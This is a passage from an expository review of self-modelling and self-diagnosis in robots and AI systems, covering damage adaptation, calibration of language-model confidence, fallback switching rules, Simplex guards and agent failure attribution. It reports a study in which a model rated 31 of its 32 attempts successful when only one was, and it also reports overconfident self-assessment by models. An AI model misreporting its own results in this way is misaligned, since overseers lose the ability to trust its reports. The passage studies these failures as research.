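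and learns to predict this gap for untested gaits from the pattern of which feet touch the ground and when. It then favours gaits that are fast in simulation and have a small predicted gap.

After 25 tests and about 20 minutes, the damaged robots reached median distances of 30 to 65 cm in three seconds. The standard gait covered 78 cm before the damage and at most 26 cm after it. The old self-model also helped to catch bad measurements. The robot used a camera to estimate how far it had moved, and a simpler search method sometimes found gaits that made the camera system greatly overestimate the distance. T-Resilience avoided such gaits because the measured distances were so far from the self-model's predictions.

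In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) moved most of the search to before the robot was damaged. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, classifies gaits by the proportion of time each of the six legs spends on the ground. With five levels per leg, there are 15,625 possible combinations. Simulations of the intact robot found gaits for about 13,000 of them, and the method kept the fastest one for each. The search simulated 40 million gaits and took about two weeks on one multi-core computer. The resulting map is a self-model that describes the robot's abilities but not its parts.

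After damage, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and uses the result to correct the predictions for similar gaits. Ignoring measurement noise, the correction after one test is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (measured speed − predicted speed)

where k is 1 for the tested gait and falls towards 0 for very different ones. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for a gait, but the robot manages only 0.05. A similar gait with k = 0.8 and a prediction of 0.28 drops to 0.08, while a very different one keeps its prediction of 0.25 and becomes a better choice for the next test. The choice also includes a bonus for uncertainty, so that the robot explores. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90 percent of the best speed still predicted anywhere on the map.

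The real robot needed a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds to adapt to four kinds of damage. A standard gait moved the intact robot at 0.24 m/s but the damaged robot at only 0.03 to 0.05 m/s. The new gaits reached 0.24 m/s with one leg shortened by half, 0.22 with one leg unpowered, 0.21 with one leg missing and 0.17 with two missing. A robotic arm with stuck or misaligned joints usually adapted in less than 30 seconds.

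### The price of not knowing the cause

Both methods assume that some of the intact robot's behaviours will still work after damage. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, say that this is often, but not always, true of robots that can do the same task in many ways. When the robot was missing a hind leg, about half of T-Resilience's 25 tests tipped it over and contributed nothing to the learning. T-Resilience did not do significantly better than a simple local search. Koos and colleagues concede that in such a case the robot would benefit from updating its self-model.

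*A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) argues that Cully's precomputed map fits one particular robot and may not cover every situation. A robot that recovers using such a map can report that it is walking again, but it cannot tell a technician which part to replace. What it has learned about walking on flat ground may be of little help if it next has to climb stairs or carry a load, whereas an accurate model of the broken leg would still apply.

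The trials are risky because each one moves the robot, which could hit a wall. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues therefore developed a method that plans around obstacles while the robot learns, so it can adapt during its task. In a simulation of a wheeled robot with one wheel at half speed, their method needed a median of about 22 moves to reach each target, compared with 32 for a planner that did not learn.

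A short trial can also fail to predict how a gait will perform later. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) had a simulated six-legged robot repeat each gait many times in advance and used the records to predict which gaits would last. Across 108 tests, very poor final gaits were 27.8 percentage points less common than with a method modelled on Cully's. Average quality rose by 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, although scores remained low after a leg broke or came off. Kim's predictions also used information about the damage that the comparison method lacked, including which leg was affected, so part of the gain may have come from that information.

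### Body models learned from images

Bongard's robot could model its body only as an arrangement of simple parts. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a neural network to represent the full shape of a robotic arm in any pose. The network takes in the coordinates of a point in space and the angles of the arm's joints:

(x, y, z, joint angles) → distance from the point to the arm's surface

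An output of zero means the point lies on the surface. To check a planned movement for collisions, the software can query points on an obstacle for each pose along the way. In simulation, the software produced 95 plans that the model predicted would be collision-free, and 92 were.

For training, the arm moved at random while five depth cameras around it recorded its shape. The team collected 7,888 examples at about eight seconds each, or roughly 17 hours of movement.

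The arm's software responds to damage in three stages. It first detects a change by comparing the network's predictions with the current camera images and checking whether the error has grown. It then identifies the change by finding the joint angles that best explain the shape the cameras record and comparing them with the commanded angles. When the researchers unplugged a motor, the inferred angle of that joint stayed near 90 degrees whatever the command, which suggested a broken motor. When they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, which indicated that the body's shape had changed. Finally, the software adapted by training the network further on about 50 new examples, which took about eight minutes.

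This tells a technician more than a new gait would. But the researchers allowed for only two kinds of change, a broken motor and a new shape, and tested them one at a time. A camera knocked out of position would also increase the error, and the software has no category for that. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found in *Robust Visual Embodiment* that blur and noise impaired visual self-models and their recovery from damage, and that cleaning up the images restored most of the performance.

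A robot in the field rarely has five cameras around it. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, used a single camera mounted on a four-legged robot. Their network takes five recent images and a command for each of the 12 motors, and predicts how the robot's position and orientation will change. A second network estimates from the images how the robot actually moved. When the team fitted a leg with a broken end, the prediction and the estimate diverged and the robot veered to the right. The robot then moved at random for about 30 minutes, retrained its self-model on the data and could walk forward again. The divergence showed that something had changed, but not that the leg was the cause.

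### Adapting in seconds

Some recent systems save time by covering only kinds of damage specified in advance. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, work with soft actuators whose walls form a lattice. A cut in an ordinary soft material can be anywhere and of any length, but a cut in the lattice severs a particular link, so engineers can describe the damage as a list of 54 yes-or-no entries, one for each possible cut or burn.

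Their system, LEAP, predicts the forces and torques on an actuator from its current shape. One neural network compresses the damage list into three numbers, and a second uses these numbers and the actuator's shape to make the prediction. The software selects 30 representative damage states in advance. After real damage, it leaves both networks unchanged and looks for the weighted combination of the 30 predictions that best matches new measurements:

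predicted force = a₁ × prediction₁ + a₂ × prediction₂ + … + a₃₀ × prediction₃₀

Finding the weights is a simple least-squares calculation. For a single actuator, the process takes 37 seconds: 30 to collect data, 5 to prepare it and 2 to calculate. Adaptation cut the prediction error for damaged actuators by an average of 87 percent.

The team also put six actuators into a soft wrist, which served as the only sensor for a robot arm tracing a curved surface. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85 percent of the path. After the researchers burned one actuator and cut another, the arm lost contact before the end of the path, but adapting over three trials restored contact to 85 percent. LEAP could also adapt to actuators repaired with glue, which were not in its training. Adapting this quickly depends on earlier work, including more than six hours of recordings from intact and deliberately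 damaged actuators. LEAP also needs reference measurements of force, or a known weight to lift, while it adapts.

| Method | New data after damage | Time to adapt | What it reveals about the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard, Zykov and Lipson | 16 movements | About 250 minutes in Koos and colleagues' version | Size of each body part |
| T-Resilience | 25 gait tests | About 20 minutes | Which gaits no longer work as predicted |
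| Intelligent Trial and Error | 8 gait tests (median) | 66 seconds (median) | Which gaits no longer work as predicted |
| Chen and colleagues | About 50 observations | About 8 minutes of training | Broken motor or changed shape |
| Hu and colleagues | 7,000 steps | About 30 minutes of movement, plus training | That the robot moves differently |
| LEAP | 30 seconds of measurements | 37 seconds | How forces have changed |

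The robots and tasks differ too much to rank the methods by these times. Still, the two fastest methods did most of their work before the damage, and neither identifies the broken part.

Other recent work has returned to diagnosis. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a robot that works out which leg segments it has lost. It walks with its normal gait, records its body's motion and uses simulations of probable damage to interpret the data. Walking normally avoids random test movements, which could worsen the damage. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026), a model of a vehicle's motion adapts to a natural-language description of damage, such as a punctured tyre or a broken axle. The descriptions came from the simulator's record of broken parts, so a real vehicle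 would still need a way to find out what had broken.

### What a learned body model leaves out

A learned self-model can match the available data closely and still be wrong about the body. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compared two models of a simulated arm that looked the same and differed only in the position and direction of the joint axes. The two models produced images of similar quality, but one misjudged the position of the arm's tip by 34 mm on average and the other by 2.5 mm. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model had the better image score.

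Planning with the models did not expose the problem either. Each model predicted that its planned movements would bring the tip to within about 0.03 mm of the target. When the simulated arm carried out the plans, it missed by an average of 7.6 mm with one model and 2.3 mm with the other. Chen and Tan conclude that a self-model used for control needs to be checked against independent measurements of where the robot ends up.

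These models also cover different aspects of the body. Chen and colleagues' network represents geometry, so it can predict whether an arm will hit a box but not how much force the arm will need. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) similarly learned the shape of its body and used it to copy human movements, but its self-model did not include the physics of balance, so the robot needed external support. Hu and colleagues' model captures dynamics in the sense that it predicts how commands will move the robot, but it does not explicitly describe the parts that produce the motion.

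None of the models includes the software that learns and plans. Livingstone had the same kind of gap, so it could not diagnose the stuck executive on Deep Space 1. When a prediction fails, these systems attribute the error to a change in the body or in what the body can do. Suppose a bug delays the commands to one leg by half a second. Bongard's method would look for a body that fits the new data and might settle on a shorter leg. Intelligent Trial and Error might find a gait that tolerates the delay, but the bug would remain. If the bug were in the learning software, the robot would build its new self-model with the faulty program.

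## Predicting errors and switching to a reduced mode of operation

The robots in the previous section adapted after damage had changed how they moved. Sometimes a system can act before a likely failure happens. To do so, it needs an estimate of the chance that its next output will be wrong, and a rule for deciding whether to carry on, slow down, hand control to something simpler or ask a person.

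### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

A drone flying through a forest with one camera has to estimate how far away the trees are, and glare, blur or a sudden turn can spoil its estimates. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes a drone with a second model that takes the same camera images and predicts whether the distance estimates will be good enough to steer by.

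To collect training data, the team mounted a stereo camera next to the single camera. For each image, their software sorted a set of possible flight paths into clear and blocked, first using the single camera's depth estimates and then using the more reliable stereo depth. The share of paths on which the two agreed became the training label, so nobody had to label images by hand. In flight, the model computes a failure score between 0 and 1 from the current image and the motion between recent images. If the score exceeds 0.5, the drone abandons its plan and moves for three seconds without turning, because turns and bad exposure are known to impair its vision.

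With the second model, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to step in, and the gain over flying without it was largest in dense forest. The second model also identified bad images better than the depth software's own uncertainty estimates did. For one of the three depth methods tested, those estimates were barely better than chance, probably because a method that measures depth poorly also estimates its own errors poorly.

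Despite the name, this isn't introspection as defined earlier. The second model takes camera images as input rather than the internal state of the depth software, so an outsider with the same images and flight records could train an identical one. It has learned something closer to an FMEA table, a record of which conditions go with which failures.

Predicting a crash is harder than predicting a bad depth estimate because robots seldom crash, which leaves few examples to learn from. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) splits the problem in two:

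p(failure | image) = ∫ p(failure | φ) p(φ | image) dφ

Here φ is a short description of the likely perception errors. Perception errors are common, so a robot has plenty of data for learning to predict φ from an image. It has to rely on the rare crashes only to learn the much simpler step from φ to failure.

### Five sources of doubt

A single failure score doesn't tell a supervisor what is wrong. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, therefore split a machine's confidence in a task into five factors, a scheme they call factorized machine self-confidence. Their example is a driverless truck that must deliver doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. Before it leaves, a supervisor with no detailed knowledge of the software has to decide whether to let it go. Each factor answers a different question:

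- **Alignment with user intent:** Did the truck translate the supervisor's instructions into the right goals?
- **Model and data validity:** Does its model of the roads and the gang match what the sensors report?
- **Solver quality:** Is its planning method good enough for this problem, given the shortcuts it has to take?
- **Expected outcome:** Even with a correct model and a good plan, how likely is an acceptable result?
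- **Past experience:** How did earlier attempts at similar tasks turn out?

The right response depends on what the doubt is about. More computing time may help if the doubt is about the solver. If it is about the expected outcome, the supervisor may have to delay the delivery or accept a later arrival.

So far, Israelsen and colleagues have worked out how to calculate only two factors, solver quality and expected outcome. To assess the expected outcome, the truck simulates the delivery many times and compares the results with a standard, such as arriving on time without being caught. But the simulations rely on the truck's own model, so if a bridge on its map has since closed, the truck could arrive on time in every simulation and report high confidence. The model validity factor is meant to catch such errors, but they have not yet worked out how to calculate it.

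The scheme also leaves open how to combine the factors. In an earlier version, described in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), a score of +1 means that every aspect of the task is well within the system's abilities, and the lowest score means that some aspect is completely outside them. A simple average would not fit these definitions, because four high factor scores could offset a fatal weakness in the fifth.

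### A language model's probability that its answer is right

Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence from the probability it gives to the tokens of an answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this with models of up to 52 billion parameters, small by today's standards. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to options closely matched how often those options were correct.

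Open-ended questions needed another method, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. The researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it the question and answer together and asked whether the answer was true. The probability it gave to "True", called P(True), served as its estimate that the answer was correct. This estimate improved when the model also saw several of its other attempts at the question.

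"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes training a model with an extra output that predicts P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. After training on trivia, this output could partly distinguish the mathematics and coding questions that the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

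Many commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities, so recent studies mostly ask a model to state its confidence as a number.

### Calibration and selective prediction

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. Researchers sort N answers into bands by stated confidence and average the gaps, weighting each band b by its number of answers n_b:

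ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | mean confidence in band b − share correct in band b |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90 percent confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75 percent. On the other 40 it states 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60 percent. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A calibrated model can still be useless for deciding which answers to trust. If a model is right 80 percent of the time and always states 80 percent confidence, its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong answers have the same stated confidence. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

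The Brier score reflects both qualities. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and stating 50 percent every time gives 0.25.

In selective prediction, a system answers only if its confidence c reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. Two quantities describe the result:

share answered = (cases with c ≥ τ) / N

error rate = (wrong answers with c ≥ τ) / (cases with c ≥ τ)

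If the model above answers everything, it gets 31 percent wrong. With a threshold τ of 0.9, it answers 60 questions and gets 25 percent of those wrong. Using a threshold this way requires only a useful ranking and some past cases from which to choose τ. Weighing the risk of an error against the downside of avoiding it also requires the probability to be roughly right.

### How well calibrated recent models are

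Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88 percent, but their average accuracy was 79 percent. They were most overconfident on hard tests and were underconfident on easy ones.

One test made difficulty easy to control. The models received a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, the average stated chance was 34.2 percent, but the true chance was 9.6 percent according to US life tables. Harder questions seem to lower accuracy more than they lower confidence. This is a problem for predicting errors, because the models' estimates are worst where errors are most likely.

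In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 four-option questions, some of them unanswerable without special access, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that random guessing with a stated confidence of 25 percent would give. But a good Brier score can come mainly from accuracy. A model that got 90 percent of the questions right and always claimed certainty would score 0.10 without ever signalling that an answer might be wrong.

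An AI agent often needs to estimate its chance of success before it starts work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had three models predict their success on command-line tasks before attempting them. The predictions of the largest model, GLM-5.2, were 13 to 15 percentage points too high, while those of two models with 9 billion parameters were 22 to 41 points too high. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

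The gap was even larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. Its average estimate for the 87 valid problems was 61.7 percent, but it settled nine of them, or 10.3 percent. The selection probably widened the gap, because choosing problems with high estimates tends to favor those the model has overestimated.

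The estimates were still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 percent or more, but only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use them to decide which problem to try first, but not to judge whether the attempt was likely to succeed.

A model may have better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' activations contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one underlying their stated confidence. The paper's method reads the first signal and adds a steering vector to make the stated confidence match it. This substantially reduced calibration error in every model tested, but it requires access to the activations.

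### When to switch

Suppose that a failure costs 100 units. Switching to a reduced mode costs 5, because the system does less or works more slowly, and the reduced mode itself fails 1 percent of the time. If p is the chance of failure in normal operation, then

expected cost of carrying on = 100p

expected cost of switching = 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 6

The system should switch when p exceeds 6 percent. More generally, if a failure costs C and the reduced mode costs c and fails with probability q, the rule is to switch when

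p > q + c/C

Suppose an overconfident system reports a 3 percent chance of failure when the true figure is 12 percent. The decision rule is correct, but the wrong estimate leads the system to continue, because it compares an expected loss of 3 units for continuing with 6 for switching. The true expected loss from continuing is 12 units, 6 more than from switching. Over 1,000 such decisions, the system would fail about 120 times instead of 10 and lose 12,000 units in total instead of 6,000.

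An error in the estimate matters only if it puts the system on the wrong side of the threshold. A system that estimated 7 percent when the true figure was 12 would still switch, so the error would do no harm. But if it estimated 12 percent when the true figure was 3, it would give up 6 units to avoid an expected loss of 3.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, observed the same kind of loss in language models. They offered each model a series of coding tasks that paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure, chosen so that the model could solve about half. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the choices were poor. A model that gives itself an 80 percent chance on a task expects to earn 60 cents. If its real chance is 50 percent, it will earn nothing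 on average.

The models could see the results of their earlier tasks, but some learned little from them. GPT 4.1 barely lowered its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, learning to accept only about half the tasks, and earned more, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

If a system logs its predictions and their outcomes, its designers can correct a steady bias. Suppose cases rated at a 3 percent risk of failure actually fail 12 percent of the time. Among 100 such cases, the designers would see about 12 failures instead of 3, enough to notice the bias. They could then treat a reported 3 percent as 12 percent, as long as conditions stay similar. Asking the system for a new estimate later in a task may not help. Barkan and colleagues found that all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through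 longer software-repair tasks.

### A ladder of reduced modes

Many systems have several reduced modes and can use the same reasoning to choose between them. The figures below are for an invented delivery robot, again with a penalty of 100 for failure. Each total is the penalty for using the mode plus 100 times its chance of failing in the given conditions.

| Mode | Cost of using it | Total in clear conditions | Total in glare |
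|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 0 | 1 (1% failure) | 12 (12% failure) |
| Half speed | 2 | 2.5 (0.5% failure) | 8 (6% failure) |
| Crawl, using radar only | 5 | 6 (1% failure) | 6 (1% failure) |
| Stop and wait for a remote operator | 10 | 10.2 (0.2% failure) | 10.2 (0.2% failure) |

Normal speed is best in clear conditions. In glare, the best choice is to move very slowly using radar, and if the radar were also broken, the next choice would be half speed. A language model can have a similar series of fallbacks, such as spending more computation on a question, passing it to a stronger model, asking a person or declining to answer.

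### A simple controller that takes over

The switching rule fails if the estimate of p is badly wrong. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, does not estimate p. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple one stands by. Engineers can verify the simple controller's behaviour mathematically. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, a decision module checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

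For example, a car might be moving at 20 metres per second, with a simple controller that can only brake, at 5 m/s². The complex controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. In that time the car would travel about 2 metres and reach 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes v²/2a = 20.2²/10, or about 40.8 metres. So if an obstacle is less than about 42.8 metres ahead, the decision module has to reject the command and brake. This check doesn't depend on how the complex controller works or how often it makes mistakes.

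The guarantee depends on the assumptions about the car and the obstacle. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car at only 1 m/s², it would need more than 200 metres to stop. The module also needs the obstacle's position.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses this last problem for self-driving cars. Engineers can build a simple, well-verified guard that checks each driving decision against the car's model of its surroundings. But the car uses machine learning to build that model from camera images and other sensor data. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path straight through them. One alternative is a guard with its own simple sensor, like the radar in automatic emergency braking.

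Such a guard is more independent but also cruder. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main system correctly recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an unknown object and slams on the brakes, which could cause a rear-end collision. They suggest adding a third system between the two, with a simpler learned model than the main system's. This third system might treat the box as a possible hazard and change lanes early. It would only have to reduce how often the emergency brakes are needed, not guarantee safety.

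### Learning when to ask a person

Asking a human for help is often the most reliable reduced mode, but it is slow and expensive. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) proposes that robots use their predicted perception errors to request supervision only when they need it.

Robots can also use people's responses to learn when to ask. Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed what they call competence-aware systems, which have several levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person does the task. At the next, the robot asks permission before it acts. Above that, it acts while a person watches and can take over, and at the highest level it acts alone. The robot learns from approvals, refusals and takeovers which level suits each situation.

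Suppose a delivery robot asks a person for approval before it crosses a junction. The person has approved 49 of 50 requests at quiet junctions but only 12 of 20 at busy ones. The robot can save the person's time by no longer asking at quiet junctions, but it should keep asking at busy ones.

The robot learns what the person will allow, which may differ from what is safe. A bored supervisor who approves every request would teach it that it is competent everywhere. Once the robot stops asking, it also gets less of the feedback that could reveal that a quiet junction has become busy.

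### Ranking recovery actions

A system that is already in trouble must choose how to recover. Livingstone searched a written model for the least demanding commands that would restore a working configuration. *CRRL* (Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen, 2026) instead ranks recovery actions by predicted collision risk.

The researchers worked with a simulated car whose driving network had learned by trial and error. A separate recovery module takes over if the car hits something, leaves the road or stays almost still for more than 50 time steps. The module chooses from a short list of manoeuvres, such as reversing straight or reversing to the left, and compares them using a graph of the influences between steering, speed, the distance to other vehicles and collisions. The researchers drew the graph's arrows from their knowledge of driving and took the probabilities from driving logs. In their example,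 the graph gives a 72 percent chance of a collision for reversing hard left and 35 percent for reversing straight, so the module reverses straight.

These numbers are P(collision | action, state), which Fatima and colleagues use to approximate the effect of choosing the action. As with the rover's resetting camera, an unrecorded cause can make this probability differ from the actual effect. For example, if the cars in the logs mostly reversed hard left when a wall blocked the other directions, reversing hard left would look more dangerous than it is.

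The researchers also used the graph in training. When the car was recovering, the driving network received extra reward for actions with a low predicted risk. To see which parts of the system helped, the researchers compared four versions, with 20 runs of each on three kinds of road. In two of the versions, the module tried its manoeuvres in rotation. The table gives the average reward (higher is better).

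| Driving network | Recovery module | Straight road | Roundabout | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 92 | 57 | −48 |
| Original | Tries manoeuvres in rotation | −44 | −4 | −67 |
| Retrained | Tries manoeuvres in rotation | 51 | 99 | −4 |
| Retrained | Ranks manoeuvres by risk | 34 | 70 | 32 |

Adding the recovery module to the original network lowered the average reward on all three roads. The network had never trained with the module, and after a recovery it tended to repeat the actions that had got the car stuck. With the same module, the retrained network did significantly better in 10 of 15 comparisons (five measures on each road).

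Ranking the manoeuvres while driving was significantly better than rotation in only one of 15 comparisons, about as many as chance alone would produce. On the straight road, the original network without any recovery module did best.

The retraining added both practice with the recovery module and the extra reward from the graph. No version had the practice without the reward, so the benefit may have come from practice alone, as Fatima and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that the retrained network using rotation had 155 to 607 percent more collisions than the original network driving alone, and that the collision rates are too high for safe deployment.

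### Where prediction and switching go wrong

An unfamiliar input can mislead the error predictor as well as the system it monitors. Daftry and colleagues' drone correctly raised an alarm over open ground, which it had not encountered before, but the method does not guarantee an alarm for every unfamiliar scene. For example, a calm pond reflecting trees might produce false depth estimates in a sharp, well-lit image of the kind the predictor has learned to associate with low error. A low failure score can therefore mean either that conditions are good or that the predictor was not trained on similar inputs.

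A fault that affects both the system and its monitor can remove most of the protection the monitor provides. Suppose a vision system fails in 1 percent of cases and a monitor misses one failure in ten. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the failure, 0.1 percent of cases will be uncaught failures. But suppose glare causes half of the failures and also blinds the monitor. The monitor then misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 0.55 percent of cases, more than five times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby note that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but that it is hard to show how much the diversity helps in a particular case.

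A language model that checks its own work is an extreme case of a checker sharing the faults of the system it checks. The same problem affects models that judge their own conduct. In one of Suvarna and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful, but only one was.

Switching on false alarms can do more harm than the predictor prevents, especially if failures are rare. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 decisions, and a predictor catches 90 percent of the failures but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the other cases. In 100,000 decisions, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so the chance of failure after an alarm is 1.8 percent. With the costs used earlier, this is well below the 6 percent threshold, and the system should ignore the alarm. If it switched at every alarm, its total cost would be about 31,500 units, compared with 10,000 without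 a predictor.

A fallback that rarely runs may not work when it is needed. The example assumed that the reduced mode fails 1 percent of the time. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure. If a fallback has worked in all of 50 trials, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 6 percent, which would raise the switching threshold from 6 to 11 percent. The trials also need to include the conditions that would trigger the switch, because a controller that works on a dry test track may still fail in the rain that blinded the main system.

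## Finding the cause of an AI agent's failed run

A fallback limits the harm from a failure, and a confidence estimate can warn of one, but neither identifies the cause. An AI agent pursues a goal by reasoning and acting in many small steps, and its run can fail even if no part is broken. The agent may misread a table or rely on a false assumption, and the error may not show until dozens of steps later. To find the cause, a person or a program has to work back through a record of the run.

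*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls the record of an agent's run a trajectory. Each step contains the agent's written reasoning, its proposed response, the actions it took and what it observed afterwards. Many failures are visible only in the trajectory, because an agent can produce a wrong result without any error message. Failures are also hard to reproduce because language models choose their words partly at random. The same task may succeed on the next run, so developers may be unable to tell a defect from bad luck.

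### A program that explained its own misunderstandings

Programs that diagnose their own reasoning are older than language-model agents. *Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes Meta-AQUA, a program that read simple computer-generated stories and tried to explain their events. In these stories, a musician called Elvis lodges with a family, and a police officer sometimes visits with a drug-detection dog.

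As it read, Meta-AQUA recorded each decision and the knowledge behind it. It detected failures by comparing the explanation it expected with the one the story later gave:

- **Contradiction:** The two explanations differed.
- **Impasse:** The program had tried to find an explanation and could not.
- **Surprise:** It had not tried, but should have.
- **False expectation:** It expected something that never came.
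- **Unexpected success:** It expected to be wrong but was right.

These are only symptoms. To find the causes, Meta-AQUA used a library of stored causal patterns, such as one for forgetting. It used the symptom to retrieve a pattern, compared it with the record of its reasoning and rejected it if the two conflicted. An accepted pattern came with learning goals, which specified how the program's knowledge should change. A planner then chose and ordered learning algorithms to achieve these goals.

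In one story, the dog barks at a vase, and Meta-AQUA learns that dogs bark at containers with contraband inside. In the next, the dog barks at a rug that has marijuana under it. A rug isn't a container, so the program does not retrieve the explanation it has just learned and reaches an impasse. At first it cannot determine whether it lacks an explanation or has one that it failed to retrieve. When the story supplies the explanation, the program starts to store it as new, finds the similar one from the vase story and merges the two. It files the result under hiding places instead of containers so that it can retrieve the explanation next time.

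The diagnosis was introspective in the sense used here because it depended on a record of the program's own processing. The program also had privileged access, since nobody could have reconstructed that record from the stories and answers alone.

Cox and Ram compared the full program with two reduced versions. One still diagnosed its failures but set no learning goals and ran its learning algorithms in random order. The other did not learn at all. Each version earned one point for asking a question about a puzzling event, a second for giving any answer and a third if the answer was correct. Over six runs with 166 stories in total, the full program averaged 93.7 points per run, the version without learning goals 76.0 and the version without learning 46.7.

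The order matters because one algorithm can undo the work of another. Suppose one deletes low-confidence memories and another raises the confidence of useful ones. If the deletion runs first, the program loses useful memories that the other algorithm would have saved.

Cox and Ram conclude that badly ordered learning can be worse than none. Their evidence is one story in the fourth run, on which the ablated version scored 6 points and the version without learning scored 7. But the ablated version earned more total points than the version without learning in all six runs. The experiment also did not test the value of diagnosis itself, because both learning versions had it. Meta-AQUA never checked whether a repair had worked, because Cox and Ram had not implemented that step.

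### Note, assess, guide

In the 2000s, Anderson, Perlis and their colleagues developed a simpler scheme called the metacognitive loop. A system using it detects when something violates its expectations, assesses what kind of problem it is and how serious, then chooses a response and carries it out. It might try again, ask for help, learn more or ignore the problem.

Researchers tested the loop on a program that learned by trial and error where to find rewards on a grid. When they moved the rewards, an ordinary learner kept returning to the old places and adapted slowly. With the loop, the program detected that its rewards no longer matched the expected rewards, then either explored more or discarded what it had learned and started again. It recovered faster than the ordinary learner, especially after large changes.

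The loop needs far less knowledge than Meta-AQUA's library contains because its assessment can be very coarse. A program can start learning again without identifying why its old behavior stopped working, just as a damaged robot can find a new gait without identifying which leg broke. But starting again is a poor remedy when an agent has made one mistake in hours of work on a task.

### The decisive step

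For language-model agents, the equivalent of diagnosis is failure attribution: finding the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the notation used earlier for interventions,

decisive step = the smallest t for which the run succeeds given do(correct step t)

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several agents count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieves a table that lists *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent leaves out *Demon Slayer* and puts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. The answer given at step 19 is five films, but the correct count is six. The error is visible at step 19, but the decisive step is 16, because the table retrieved at step 12 was correct.

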